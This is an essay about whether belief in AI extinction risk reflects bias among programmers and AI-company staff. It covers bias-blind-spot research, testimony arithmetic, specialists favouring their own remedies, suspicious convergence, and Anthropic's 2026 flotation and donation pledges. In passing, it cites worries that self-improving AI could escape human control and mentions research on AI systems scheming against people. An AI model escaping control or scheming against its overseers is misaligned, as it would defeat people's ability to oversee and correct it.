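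The remaining method is the one people use against Aksel's father, which is to name something that tends to bias people and show that it applies. Critics of AI risk mostly rely on this method. To use it properly, they also have to look for anything that might counteract the bias. Aksel's father might be a professional contest judge with special training in not favouring his own students. A programmer's expertise could also counteract bias, so critics have to consider it as well as the salary. Ballantyne adds that people sometimes expect others to be more biased than they are, and suspect bias more readily in those they disagree with. Among American and Canadian students, those who opposed the invasion of Iraq thought the US president was more swayed by self-interest than those who supported it did. Plunkett and colleagues found that people judged debunking explanations in a similarly partisan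 way. People were more sceptical of a scientific explanation for their own beliefs if it involved something malfunctioning, and less sceptical of such an explanation for beliefs they opposed.

The bias blind spot, people's tendency to see themselves as less biased than others, is behind much of this. Psychologists have measured it several times. In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) described 14 biases to 661 Americans and asked them how strongly each applied to them and to the average American, on a scale from 1 to 7. People rated the average American 1.48 points higher than themselves. The blind spot was at least marginally significant in 85.2 percent of individuals, and only one person showed a significant difference in the other direction.

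Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated parts of the original 2002 research with 969 people. Participants rated themselves as less biased than others by about one standard deviation, which is a large gap for psychology. Unlike the original researchers, Chandrashekar and colleagues found that people also rated themselves more favourably on ordinary failings such as procrastination, though that gap was only about a third as large. They also mention a finding that doctors thought gifts from drug companies strongly affected their colleagues' judgement but not their own.

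These ratings may exaggerate the blind spot. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, found the gap again among 1,057 people, but at 0.40 to 0.45 standard deviations it was less than half the size. They suspect that the questions create part of it. Participants first read that people in general have a certain bias, so when they then rate the average person as biased, they may only be repeating what they were told. In the 2002 research, people who rated one of their own parents mostly thought the parent no more biased than themselves. Still, feeling unusually objective isn't good evidence of being so, since Mandel and colleagues found that people with a larger blind spot generally weren't less biased.

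If the blind spot is real, critics will tend to feel sure that technologists are biased, and technologists will tend to feel sure that they aren't, whoever is right. Ballantyne concludes that people should usually let disagreement lower their confidence more than they do. He may be too pessimistic about self-correction. He warns that trying to argue against one's own view can backfire, but in the lawsuit experiment, students who had to list the weaknesses of their own case lost nearly all of their bias, though it probably helped that the experimenters required it.

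### How much a biased endorsement is worth

A small calculation shows what happens to testimony when some of the people giving it are biased. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose that a share *m* of a group endorses a claim whatever the evidence. The others respond to evidence, though imperfectly: each endorses the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. You ask one member at random, without knowing which sort of person you have found, and they endorse it. To see how strongly this supports the claim, divide the probability of hearing an endorsement if the claim is true by the probability of hearing one if it is false. This is the likelihood ratio:

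[*m* + 0.8(1 − *m*)] / [*m* + 0.2(1 − *m*)]

Multiplying your previous odds by this ratio gives your new odds. The last column of the table assumes that you started at 50 percent.

| Share who endorse regardless (*m*) | Chance of endorsement if true | Chance of endorsement if false | Likelihood ratio | Your new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 60% |
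| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 | about 1.07 | about 52% |

As bias spreads through the group, an endorsement becomes nearly worthless as evidence. But the ratio never falls below 1, because its numerator exceeds its denominator by 0.6(1 − *m*), which can't be negative. So bias can weaken an endorsement's support for a claim, but it can't turn the endorsement into evidence against the claim. Someone who hears that programmers fear AI, and becomes more confident that it's safe because programmers are self-important, is making a mistake unless programmers are less likely to sound the alarm when the danger is real than when it isn't.

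Weak endorsements can add up. With *m* at 0.9, about 22 of them provide as much evidence as one from an unbiased group. This holds only if the members judge independently, and people who read the same blogs and attend the same conferences don't.

Now suppose that the member you ask rejects the claim. Only people who respond to evidence do this, so the probability of a rejection is 0.2(1 − *m*) if the claim is true and 0.8(1 − *m*) if it is false. The (1 − *m*) cancels, and the ratio is 1 to 4 for any *m* below 1. If you started at 50 percent, you should drop to 20 percent, however large the biased share of the group is.

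This is why a statement against interest, a claim that costs the person who makes it, keeps its weight. In this example the group's motive favours endorsing the claim, so the dissent is the costly statement. In a company whose staff had reason to play down a danger, it would be the warning. The result is especially useful if Ballantyne is right, since an outsider can seldom estimate *m* with any confidence and here doesn't need to. (It does assume that nobody has a motive to dissent. If some people do, dissent loses weight as well.)

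How you came across the dissenter also matters. In a group of 1,000 people with *m* at 0.9, you would expect about 20 dissenters if the claim is true and about 80 if it is false. A journalist who looks for a dissenter will almost certainly find one in either case, so readers of the interview learn very little unless they know how many other dissenters there are.

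## Whether AI risk appeals because it makes programmers' skills decisive

Matthews's line about computer science majors rests on a general claim that people overrate the problems their own skills could solve. On this view, programmers overrate AI risk because it would make their skills decisive. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski, another critic, has said that believers want the world to be a programming problem. The motive need not be financial, since a programmer who gave away all their money could still enjoy being needed.

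The idea is older than the worry about AI. In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan named it the "law of the instrument" and illustrated it with a small boy who, given a hammer, finds that everything around him needs hammering. Kaplan thought scientists tend to frame their problems so that the solutions require techniques they are good at. A year earlier the psychologist Silvan Tomkins had made a similar point about computers, writing that a researcher who has a machine with plenty of storage and no feelings will probably study memory and problem solving rather than love and hate.

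### Evidence from doctors and managers

Prostate cancer is a good test of Kaplan's law, because urologists (who operate) and radiation oncologists (who give radiotherapy) often advise the same patients. Fowler and colleagues surveyed 504 urologists and 559 radiation oncologists in the United States for *Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists* (2000). Most doctors in each group recommended their own specialty's treatment for cancer that had not spread, according to Relias Media's *Comparing Recommendations by Urologists and Radiation Oncologists*.

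*Two specialists two recommendations* (2023) found much the same among 108 real patients who had advice from both a urologist and a radiation oncologist. Surgery made up 79 percent of the urologists' recommendations, and radiation made up 68 percent of the radiation oncologists'. The two doctors' recommendations matched for only 33 patients.

Lavallée, Fergusson and colleagues (2013), in *Radiotherapy after Radical Prostatectomy*, gave 146 Canadian specialists identical written cases, so differences between patients couldn't explain the result. In one case, a healthy 60-year-old had had a low-grade tumour removed, but there were cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue. Seventy percent of the radiation oncologists recommended radiotherapy, against 21 percent of the urologists. When the signs were worse, for example when the cancer had reached the seminal vesicles, both groups commonly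 recommended it. So the doctors' training mattered most where the case for treatment was less clear. (Only a quarter of the doctors invited took part, so the exact percentages may be off.)

Surgeons may favor surgery for reasons other than taste. They know it best, earn their living from it, and may have chosen it because they already thought it worked. But even if bias explains the whole gap, the doctors on both sides agree that the patient had cancer and disagree about how to treat it. If programmers are like these doctors, they will be too fond of technical ways to make AI safe, but it doesn't follow that they imagined the danger.

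Research on managers bears more directly on which problems people notice, but its findings are less consistent. In 1958 Dearborn and Simon had executives read a business case and name its most important problem. The executives tended to pick one from their own department. Walsh later compared managers' choices with their entire work histories and reported in *Selectivity and selective perception* that managers were not as simple-minded as others had thought. In *The selective perception of managers revisited*, Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997) concluded from a replication that the two earlier studies disagreed because they had used different procedures. Managers saw a wider range of problems when the researchers encouraged them to name more.

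That is slightly awkward for effective altruists, who like to ask which single problem matters most, much as Dearborn and Simon did. But Beyer and colleagues also found that experience in an area was mostly associated with noticing fewer of its problems. If AI researchers are like those managers, some of them may be unusually slow to see that their own technology is dangerous.

### Carey's reply and the people who worry

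In his 2015 reply to Matthews, Ryan Carey wrote that people who work on AI risk "can't win" because critics call them ignorant if they aren't computer scientists and self-serving if they are. He thought they were a healthy mixture of the two, and he told three stories to show it.

Carey thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell looked more like people overcoming a bias than giving in to one. Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, had wanted to build AI and had to switch to making it safe. Bostrom began as a philosopher and came to AI because the problem seemed important as well as interesting. Russell was already a professor of AI, and decided only during a sabbatical that Yudkowsky, whose writing style Carey calls grating, had a point.

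Russell's story is the most convincing because he didn't need AI risk to make his skills valuable, and believing in it meant accepting that his own field might be heading for disaster. Yudkowsky's is weaker evidence because, although he had to give up a plan, people who understood AI still decided the fate of the world in the new one. Bostrom's case shows that the argument can persuade someone who isn't a programmer. But a determined critic could say that he likes AI risk because it makes philosophy decisive, given how much of his argument consists of thought experiments and expected values.

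The people who understand a danger are usually the people whose work it concerns. Epidemiologists warn about pandemics and astronomers warn about asteroids, and in both cases the warning makes their own skills more important. If that is enough to discredit a warning about AI, it also discredits nearly every other expert warning.

Carey's complaint also has a weakness, because Brooks, who accused the worriers of ignorance, and Matthews, who accused them of flattering their own field, could both be right about different people. The accusations are unfair only when a single critic uses whichever one fits, so that no group of worriers could satisfy that critic.

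Two years later Bensinger answered the anonymous respondent who had joked about potato farmers. He wrote that most of the people best known for worrying about AI risk aren't primarily computer scientists, and that he had been surprised by how many were physicists. He gave no list, but his claim mostly fits the famous figures of the time. Hawking was a physicist, Bostrom a philosopher, and Musk an entrepreneur with a degree in physics. Russell was the only professor of computer science on the panel at Google, although Soares had worked as a software engineer.

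The description fits less well now, because Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent people to have become worried since then, are among the founders of modern AI. Physicists also do technical work, and many of them program. Dario Amodei trained as a physicist before he went into AI. The critics' claim would be stronger if it were about people who enjoy technical problems in general. Matthews was also writing mainly about the crowd at the conference, and the careers of a few leaders can't show what drew in everyone else. But those careers do make it unlikely that programmers invented the worry to flatter themselves, since people from several other fields found it persuasive early on.

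Bensinger also argued that AI risk would be the worst imaginable excuse for someone who already works in AI and wants to believe that their current job is the best way to improve the world. Speeding up AI in general, he wrote, is very unlikely to be a good response to the danger. Most programmers also couldn't simply switch to safety work, which often called for unusual skills. Ngo likewise recalls in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that when people in AI safety were "nerding out", it was usually over subjects such as decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) rather than machine learning.

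This is a good answer to the suspicion that an ordinary software engineer would find AI risk flattering. It works less well for a student who hasn't chosen a career and would love to hear that the world needs clever people to do mathematics. It has also become less convincing in one respect. By 2022, as Katja Grace pointed out, many people from AI safety had gone to work on making AI more capable, and some were running the companies that did so. Evidently people could believe that AI was dangerous and still decide to build it, if they thought they would be more careful than their competitors.

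### The danger and the remedy

A commenter called tomstocker objected to Bensinger's argument on different grounds. He wrote that the worriers' policies and strategies looked like attempts "to enable AI to work rather than backfire", not to reduce the risk of extinction. He was criticizing what they did about AI risk, and his criticism could be right even if they had excellent reasons for believing the risk was real.

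Carey mentions a talk in which Russell recommended less fine-tuning of deep neural networks and more work on inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine infers what people want from how they behave. Russell had helped to invent inverse reinforcement learning, so his recommendation was close to what the urologists did. That doesn't make it a bad idea, and an inventor may well know best what an invention can do. It also has no bearing on whether Russell was right that AI is dangerous.

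Matthews had said that it was hard to think of ways to tackle the problem other than more AI research, which might bring the catastrophe closer. Carey replied that people were already rallying researchers, reporting to politicians and trying to forecast the technology. He said the main aim for years had been to make safety technology advance faster than raw intelligence. He did not mention trying to stop anyone from building AI.

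Grace (2022) runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, and had spent years among people who feared that AI would kill everyone. In her experience, they had mostly dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down, and *Let's think about slowing down AI* asks why. She imagines the history as a conversation. Some people propose to design a godlike, perfectly good machine, reasoning that they are extremely smart and it might work. After a decade and a half they give up. Somebody then suggests stopping other people from building the dangerous machine, and they answer that this would mean coordinating lots of people, and they aren't delusional.

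She argues that they held technical and political work to different standards. They met enormous technical obstacles with enthusiasm but treated a political obstacle as a reason to drop the subject. If they had taken the same "can't do attitude" to technical safety, she writes, Yudkowsky would have noticed the difficulties in 2005 and gone home.

A taste for technical work would explain this double standard well, and Grace lists something like it among the less admirable motives she had come across. Working out how to make minds from mathematics is deep and interesting, and it is hard to feel that one shouldn't take part. She also mentions dislike of conflict, discomfort at siding with Luddites, and the hope that AI will arrive in time to save one's own generation from death. She wasn't sure that all of these together explained the neglect. None of them would give a person much reason to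 believe in the danger, and someone who hopes that AI will save them from dying would much rather hear that it is safe.

The worriers also had arguments for their choice. Scott Alexander's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, on Astral Codex Ten, discusses why most of the movement wasn't trying to slow AI, and is one of the pieces Grace answers. As she summarises his reasons, slowing down would mostly hold back the United States and the more careful companies, worldwide coordination looked very hard, and a campaign would turn friendly AI researchers into enemies.

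Grace tests the argument about losing a race with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build an AI. Building costs 1 unit. If only one of them builds and the world survives, the builder takes 10 units from the other. If anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which both lose 10. These are your average payoffs:

| | Your rival builds | Your rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
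| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

Your best choice depends on *p*, the chance of disaster. If your rival holds back, building earns you 9 − 20*p* on average, which beats holding back only if *p* is below 45 percent. If your rival builds, building too earns you −1 − 10*p* against −10 for holding back, so it is better only if *p* is below 90 percent. Between 45 and 90 percent, you do best by copying your rival, and if you both hold back, nobody risks anything. Above 90 percent, holding back is better whatever your rival does.

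Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, but the game suggests a way to tell whether people rejected a slowdown because of the race or because they preferred technical problems. If the race was their reason, they should have become more open to a slowdown as they grew more pessimistic. If their reason was a preference for technical problems, their estimate of the danger should have made little difference.

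Yudkowsky was about as pessimistic as anyone, but in 2022 he still doubted that restraint would help. He thought that if the leading companies held back, others could build the same thing a year or two later, not that his own side had to win. Grace replied that even a couple of years could be very valuable, because research would continue and public opinion can change quickly. A wish to be needed is a poor explanation of Yudkowsky's position, since by then he had little hope for the technical work either.

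Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, disputed part of Grace's account of the neglect. He agreed that relatively little work aimed to slow AI in the strict sense of reducing how fast its abilities improve, but pointed out that people were already doing many of the things on her list and that many of her arguments defended AI policy in general. Ngo thinks the technical focus was good for the movement, and that people who now call technical progress hopeless forget how often others have underestimated the growth of science.

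One argument against the technical focus doesn't depend on anyone's motives. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* warns that other people will misapply technical safety research if researchers don't consider how society will use it. If that is right, technical people made a serious mistake by putting off politics. But that mistake would be about how to reduce the danger, and it could only have mattered if the danger was real.

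### Politics and automated programming

After Grace's essay, slowing AI down became a much more common goal. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that roughly two-thirds of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, seem to support pausing or slowing AI. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett complains that many effective altruists now treat slowing AI as central to their identity, and that one of them publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for co-founding an AI start-up. He says he saw much less of this sort of behaviour in the movement ten years ago, though as a critic of the trend he may exaggerate it.

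The AI safety movement's demands have become plainly political. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that a movement can't stay out of politics while it asks governments to regulate computing power, make rich companies liable for harm and sign treaties with rivals. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that AI safety traditionally excluded the public by design, and urges its advocates to give up some control over how others describe the problem. People would be unlikely to want this if AI risk had attracted them by making them some of the few clever enough to help.

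If programmers believed in AI risk mainly because it made their skills decisive, we would expect them to have resisted the shift from technical research to treaties and bans. Diplomats and lawyers negotiate treaties, and a ban on training more powerful systems would put many programmers out of work. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares, who had spent years on technical research, published a book in 2025 that called instead for an international ban on building superhuman AI, a remedy that relied less on their skills.

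People like them are better evidence than the newcomers. A political organiser who joined in 2025 may overrate AI risk because reducing it requires political organisers, for the same reason Kaplan gave. Some supporters of a pause would also benefit from it. Alignment researchers would get more time to finish their work, and perhaps more prestige, so the survey result is less impressive than it looks. Ngo says that the movement's focus shifted partly because many people had come to think technical progress was hopeless, so they may have turned to politics because they saw no other option.

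In 2003 the historian Robert Kagan suggested a corollary to Kaplan's law, that people without a hammer don't want anything to look like a nail. He used it to explain why Europeans were more reluctant than Americans to use military force. By that logic, programmers should worry less about AI as it takes over programming and their skills matter less. But Coxon and Hubinger gave their warnings in September 2026, when AI was already writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing some of the safety research. This isn't decisive, because people often keep a belief after the original motive has gone, especially if they have built a career on it.

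## Whether AI risk appeals because it protects well-paid technology careers

The anonymous respondent who called AI risk "convenient" in 2017 had noticed that when people with comfortable jobs in Silicon Valley asked how to do the most good, the answer was to keep their jobs and donate. Effective altruists call it "suspicious convergence" when what someone already wanted to do also turns out, improbably, to be best for the world. Gregory Lewis, a doctor and effective altruist, wrote the best-known account of the idea in 2016.

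Lewis begins with an imaginary conversation in which Oliver tells Eleanor that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor says she mainly cares about human welfare, and Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too. She suspects that he loves opera and went looking for reasons to support it.

A scatterplot of charities can show why she is right to be suspicious. Each dot is a charity, placed farther right the more it helps the arts and higher the more it helps human welfare. The dots would form a shapeless cloud if the two measures were unrelated, and a straight line if they were perfectly correlated, in which case the best charity for the arts would always be the best for welfare. Most real pairs of measures fall in between, and their dots form an ellipse. A charity that does well on one measure tends to do fairly well on the other, but the best charity for the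 arts is rarely the best for welfare.

Lewis gives two reasons why whatever is best by one measure usually isn't best by another, as with the fastest servers in tennis, who aren't the best players. First, reaching the very top often involves trade-offs. Fit people tend to both run fast and throw far, but elite runners train for running at the expense of throwing. The second reason is chance. Only one charity is the best for the arts, but many others are very good for them, and one of those will probably do better on everything else that affects welfare.

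Suppose 1,000 charities are scored on the arts and on welfare, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The best charity for the arts will score about 3.2 standard deviations above average on that measure. We should expect its welfare score to be only half as far above average, about 1.6 standard deviations, and around 50 of the charities will score higher than that. If the correlation were 0.9, its expected welfare score would be higher, and only about two charities would exceed it.

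The coincidence is also less surprising when there are few options. Lewis writes that if the only alternative to funding the opera were punching people in the face, funding the opera would rank first on most measures.

Lewis recommends watching for beliefs that change without affecting anything else. His first example is career choice. Someone who becomes convinced that they should do as much good as possible ought to reconsider their job, but people often keep the career they chose before they had heard of effective altruism, then find reasons why it is the best thing for them to do. Lewis suspected himself of this, since he was fairly sure that his own decision to stay in medicine wasn't based on the merits.

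In two of Lewis's other examples of this mistake, people accept that the far future matters most but keep recommending the same poverty or animal charities as before. He admitted that he had found no good examples among people who worked on the far future, which included AI risk. He put this down to his own bias or to a selection effect, since few people had heard of such causes and those who had tended to be well informed. He expected supporters of these causes to make the mistake more often if the causes became better known.

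### A software engineer in 2013

Suppose a software engineer discovers effective altruism in 2013. She earns $150,000 a year, likes her job and wants to hear that she can keep it. Earning to give is a reason to keep it that doesn't require an opinion about AI. If she donates a third of her salary to buy malaria nets, she saves around nine people a year at GiveWell's estimate of about $5,500 per life.

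Now suppose she comes to believe in AI risk and sends the $50,000 to MIRI instead. She has the same job and the same amount left to live on. A debunking argument has to show that her wish to keep the job would have led her to this belief, but that wish was already satisfied. Many effective altruists seem to have been in her position, since far more respondents to the 2015 survey had given to the Against Malaria Foundation than to MIRI.

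Believing in AI risk could even have led her to give up the job. If the problem was as serious as MIRI said, perhaps she should have been working on it full time, as Nate Soares did when he left Google for MIRI in 2014. A small charity could offer her only a modest salary and no shares. And if her job involved building AI, she might have had to conclude that her work was making the problem worse.

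This is why Rob Bensinger, in his reply to the anonymous respondent, separated earning to give from AI risk and called AI risk the worst imaginable excuse for someone already working in AI. The suspicion does apply to earning to give, because people with large salaries have an obvious reason to want to hear that large salaries are good for the world. However, someone who gives away a third of her salary is giving up a lot of money for that reassurance.

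Bensinger also offered an explanation for the coincidence. An important technology will often be both dangerous and profitable to understand, so we should expect to find people who worry about AI near people who make money from it. In Lewis's terms, the two measures have a common cause, which makes them more strongly correlated. One of Lewis's readers recalled a similar defence of veganism. The claim that plants are better than meat for animals, land and water alike may sound too good to be true, but all three benefits arise because animals use much of the energy they eat for moving and thinking, and only some for growing flesh.

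But a commenter had objected to Bensinger that the worriers' strategies looked like attempts to make AI work, and that objection is stronger now than it was in 2017. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, an essay by someone who joined the movement in about 2013, describes what some of the worriers went on to build. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. They meant it as a safety technique, but it also made language models useful enough to sell. Later, at OpenAI, Amodei wanted to train a new language model on all ten thousand chips of a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver, although many colleagues doubted it would work. The essay concedes that all this might have happened without them.

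Another of Lewis's readers suggested adding to his list the claim that building enormous language models makes AI more capable and is also the best thing for safety. Lewis had been unable to find an example of this sort. The claim concerns what to do about AI risk, and only someone who already believed in the risk could make this mistake.

### What safety work pays now

An engineer in 2013 had to choose between a large salary and working on AI safety. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists. At Anthropic, they could earn a large salary while working on AI safety.

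People still move from philanthropy to AI companies. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he studied whether AI systems might seek power or scheme against people. At the end of October 2025 he left to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He explains the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). Many of its 5,300 employees will become millionaires when they sell their shares, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

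About half the staff take part in a scheme for donating shares, and Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion worth. That averages nearly $9 million per participant, not counting the shares they are keeping. A few early employees probably account for much of this, so the typical figure will be lower. A researcher doing similar safety work at a nonprofit gets no shares, and would take decades to earn $9 million even on a generous salary.

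So taking a job in AI safety is now much weaker evidence of sincerity than it was when Soares went to MIRI. It depends on the employer. (Some people have given up shares in order to warn about AI, and those people are a different matter.)

All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares to philanthropy, according to the company's prospectus. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that they hold about 1.69 billion shares. At the flotation price those were worth about $140 billion, so the pledge came to about $112 billion. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences.

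That would leave the founders with $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each. Someone who expects to keep $4 billion still has a financial motive. The prospectus also describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force, and the founders haven't settled who will get the money or when. They also wouldn't lose much influence by giving it away. A special share gives them 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a founder could donate 98 percent of their stake and still help decide how those votes are cast. However, a separate trust can appoint most of the board.

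If the founders keep their promise, greed becomes a weaker explanation of their beliefs, but they gain an altruistic motive for holding them. At $5,500 a life, $112 billion would save about 20 million people, though the cheapest ways of saving lives would run out long before the money did. A sincere altruist who owned those shares would therefore have a strong reason to want Anthropic to succeed. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning applies to any conclusion a person wants, even if the motive is unselfish.

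This motive also affects people who have never worked for an AI company. Anthropic adds up to three shares for every one that an employee donates, and Pollard reports that some observers expect charities connected to effective altruism to gain the most support. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who fund Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), invested early in Anthropic. Last year they moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally, according to a spokesperson. That deals with their own conflict of interest, but a charity that hopes for donations from Anthropic's staff may still hesitate to criticise the company. Williams (2026) concludes in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and that others should take the lead.

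### Does money bias people about the danger or about the remedy?

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI that improves itself, while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges, and states that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

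The signatories disagree about AI. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they include safety researchers, advocates of open-source software and even accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. But Soares also signed, as did Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. Anthropic answered that it wants to show a company can build AI carefully and still succeed, so that its rivals have to compete on safety too.

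Soares and Anthropic's leaders agree that AI could destroy humanity but disagree about whether careful people should build it. Money affects these two beliefs differently. Owning shares in an AI company gives someone no motive to believe that AI is dangerous, since it would be much more comfortable to think it safe. But a shareholder who already believes in the danger has a strong motive to think that the company is reducing it, because otherwise they are getting rich by putting everyone's life at risk.

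The order of events supports this, since neither Amodei nor Carlsmith can have been convinced by shares he didn't yet own. Alexander points out that Amodei was already discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology. Carlsmith wrote about the danger years before he joined Anthropic.

Amodei's views on what to do about the danger have changed more. In a 2017 interview that Alexander quotes, Amodei feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and he hoped to get them to cooperate. A policy adviser he hired at OpenAI suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. The adviser recalls that OpenAI's president kept asking how they would raise more money and win. In 2021, Amodei helped found a company that competes with OpenAI.

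A critic looking for bias should examine that decision, but it has an innocent explanation. Amodei had tried to change OpenAI from within, without much success, and in 2021 nobody knew that shares in Anthropic would be worth so much. He had also been eager to build large models before he had his own company, which suggests that curiosity or ambition may have mattered more than money. More recently, he has called for AI companies to coordinate on slowing down.

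Lewis's point about the number of options applies here. If AI is coming anyway, and the only choice is whether careful or careless people build it, then it isn't surprising that the safest option also makes the careful people rich. If there are other options, such as an agreement to stop, the coincidence needs a better explanation. Soares, writing as So8res (2026), concentrates on this in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He says the companies claim that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He has no confident answer to whether being paid billions of dollars changes the morality of that, but he is sure that anyone who builds the technology for this reason must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances.

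Participants in an exchange on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, disagreed about whether Anthropic could have achieved meaningful coordination with OpenAI and Google. One put the chance at 1 or 2 percent, since competition law might forbid it and other companies would have to join as well. Another guessed about 10 percent and thought Anthropic should hire a team of top negotiators to work on it full time. Nobody can check either estimate. The lower one may be right, but someone with shares in an AI company has a reason to prefer it, because it leaves building AI as the only option.

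Anthropic's staff think better of its strategy than Soares does, but this is weak evidence of bias, because people who think building AI is reckless don't apply to work there. Many of the signatories also have interests of their own. Several run AI companies, and charities that campaign against AI risk need donors who believe in it. Lewis suggests some ways to tell bias from inside knowledge, but they require more than counting who is on each side.

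### Do companies profit from fear?

A more cynical theory is that AI companies spread fear because it is good for business. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, listed the incentives in a letter that opens The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween issue of his newsletter from 2024:

- Companies that train large models can push for rules that burden their competitors, including those who give their models away.
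- Entrepreneurs can use the danger to interest investors, because a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot.
- Alarming claims are cheap publicity.
- Whoever raises the alarm can then play the saviour, whether with a safer product or with a new law.
- Firms that help others comply with AI rules gain customers when there are more rules.

Ng added that some people start with mild warnings, receive praise or attention, become more alarmist over time, and then feel they have to stay consistent. Someone could go through this process sincerely, so it is closer to motivated reasoning than to a deliberate business strategy.

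He also cautioned that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, which he said is why he prefers to argue about the policies themselves. He declared his own interest as a strong supporter of open-source AI. A list of incentives shows who could gain from fear, but we have to look at what companies do to find out whether they actually use fear in these ways.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then a White House adviser, made the first accusation on Ng's list when he said that Anthropic was frightening people in order to capture regulators. If he was right, the company should want demanding rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Yet the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. A draft federal law that leaked from the company in October 2026 supports parts of both complaints. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered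 the draft stronger than the main bill before Congress in some ways and weaker in others, but it would have overridden so many state laws that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing.

Replacing many state laws with one federal law could save a large company a lot of trouble, so the draft may well have been self-serving. But it isn't obvious how fear would help it pass, since frightened legislators are more likely to want the state laws as well.

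The journalist Garrison Lovely tested the wider theory in late 2024 by collecting what technology executives had said about extinction. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, so if fear of AI benefited them, their leaders should have been spreading it. Elon Musk was the only current leader of a very large technology company who had said explicitly that AI threatened human survival. Microsoft's chief executive said he was "not at all worried" that AI would soon be as capable as people. Nvidia's chief executive, who had perhaps gained more from the AI boom than anyone, compared the technology to a microwave oven. When California considered a binding safety law that year, Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it.

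This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that the whole industry is behind the warnings. It is less effective against Ng's version, because a young company might need to frighten people to raise money even if a giant like Microsoft doesn't. The three companies whose leaders had warned of extinction, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, specialised in AI. Lovely had some evidence about them. An employee at one of the three, who had discussed the subject privately with nearly everyone relevant, told him that the concern was usually genuine. He also thought that companies no longer needed frightening stories to attract investors, if they ever had.

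Anthropic warned in its flotation prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and investors still paid more than the $70 to $78 a share that the company had first suggested. The warning evidently didn't put them off, but it needn't have attracted them either. Companies have to disclose serious risks in a prospectus, and the revenue reported in this one could have been enough to attract investors. It was $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier.

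Some critics think that fear serves the companies in a less direct way, by making their work seem more important than the harm it does. The philosopher Alice Crary argues in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026) that longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's distant future should be a top priority, helps AI companies in this way. She says its supporters play down harms such as biased algorithms and heavy energy use because they treat building safe, human-level AI as philanthropy. She adds that technology billionaires pay for the institutes that promote longtermism. The Future of Life Institute, for example, received $14 million from Musk and $650 million from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

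Crary has a point about independence, since few institutes would want to offend a donor who gave them $650 million. But both the founder and the president of the Future of Life Institute signed the statement against Anthropic. If AI companies or their backers hoped to buy moral support for building AI, they didn't get it from that institute. Soares, whose organisation has worried about the distant future for longer than almost any other, wants an international ban.

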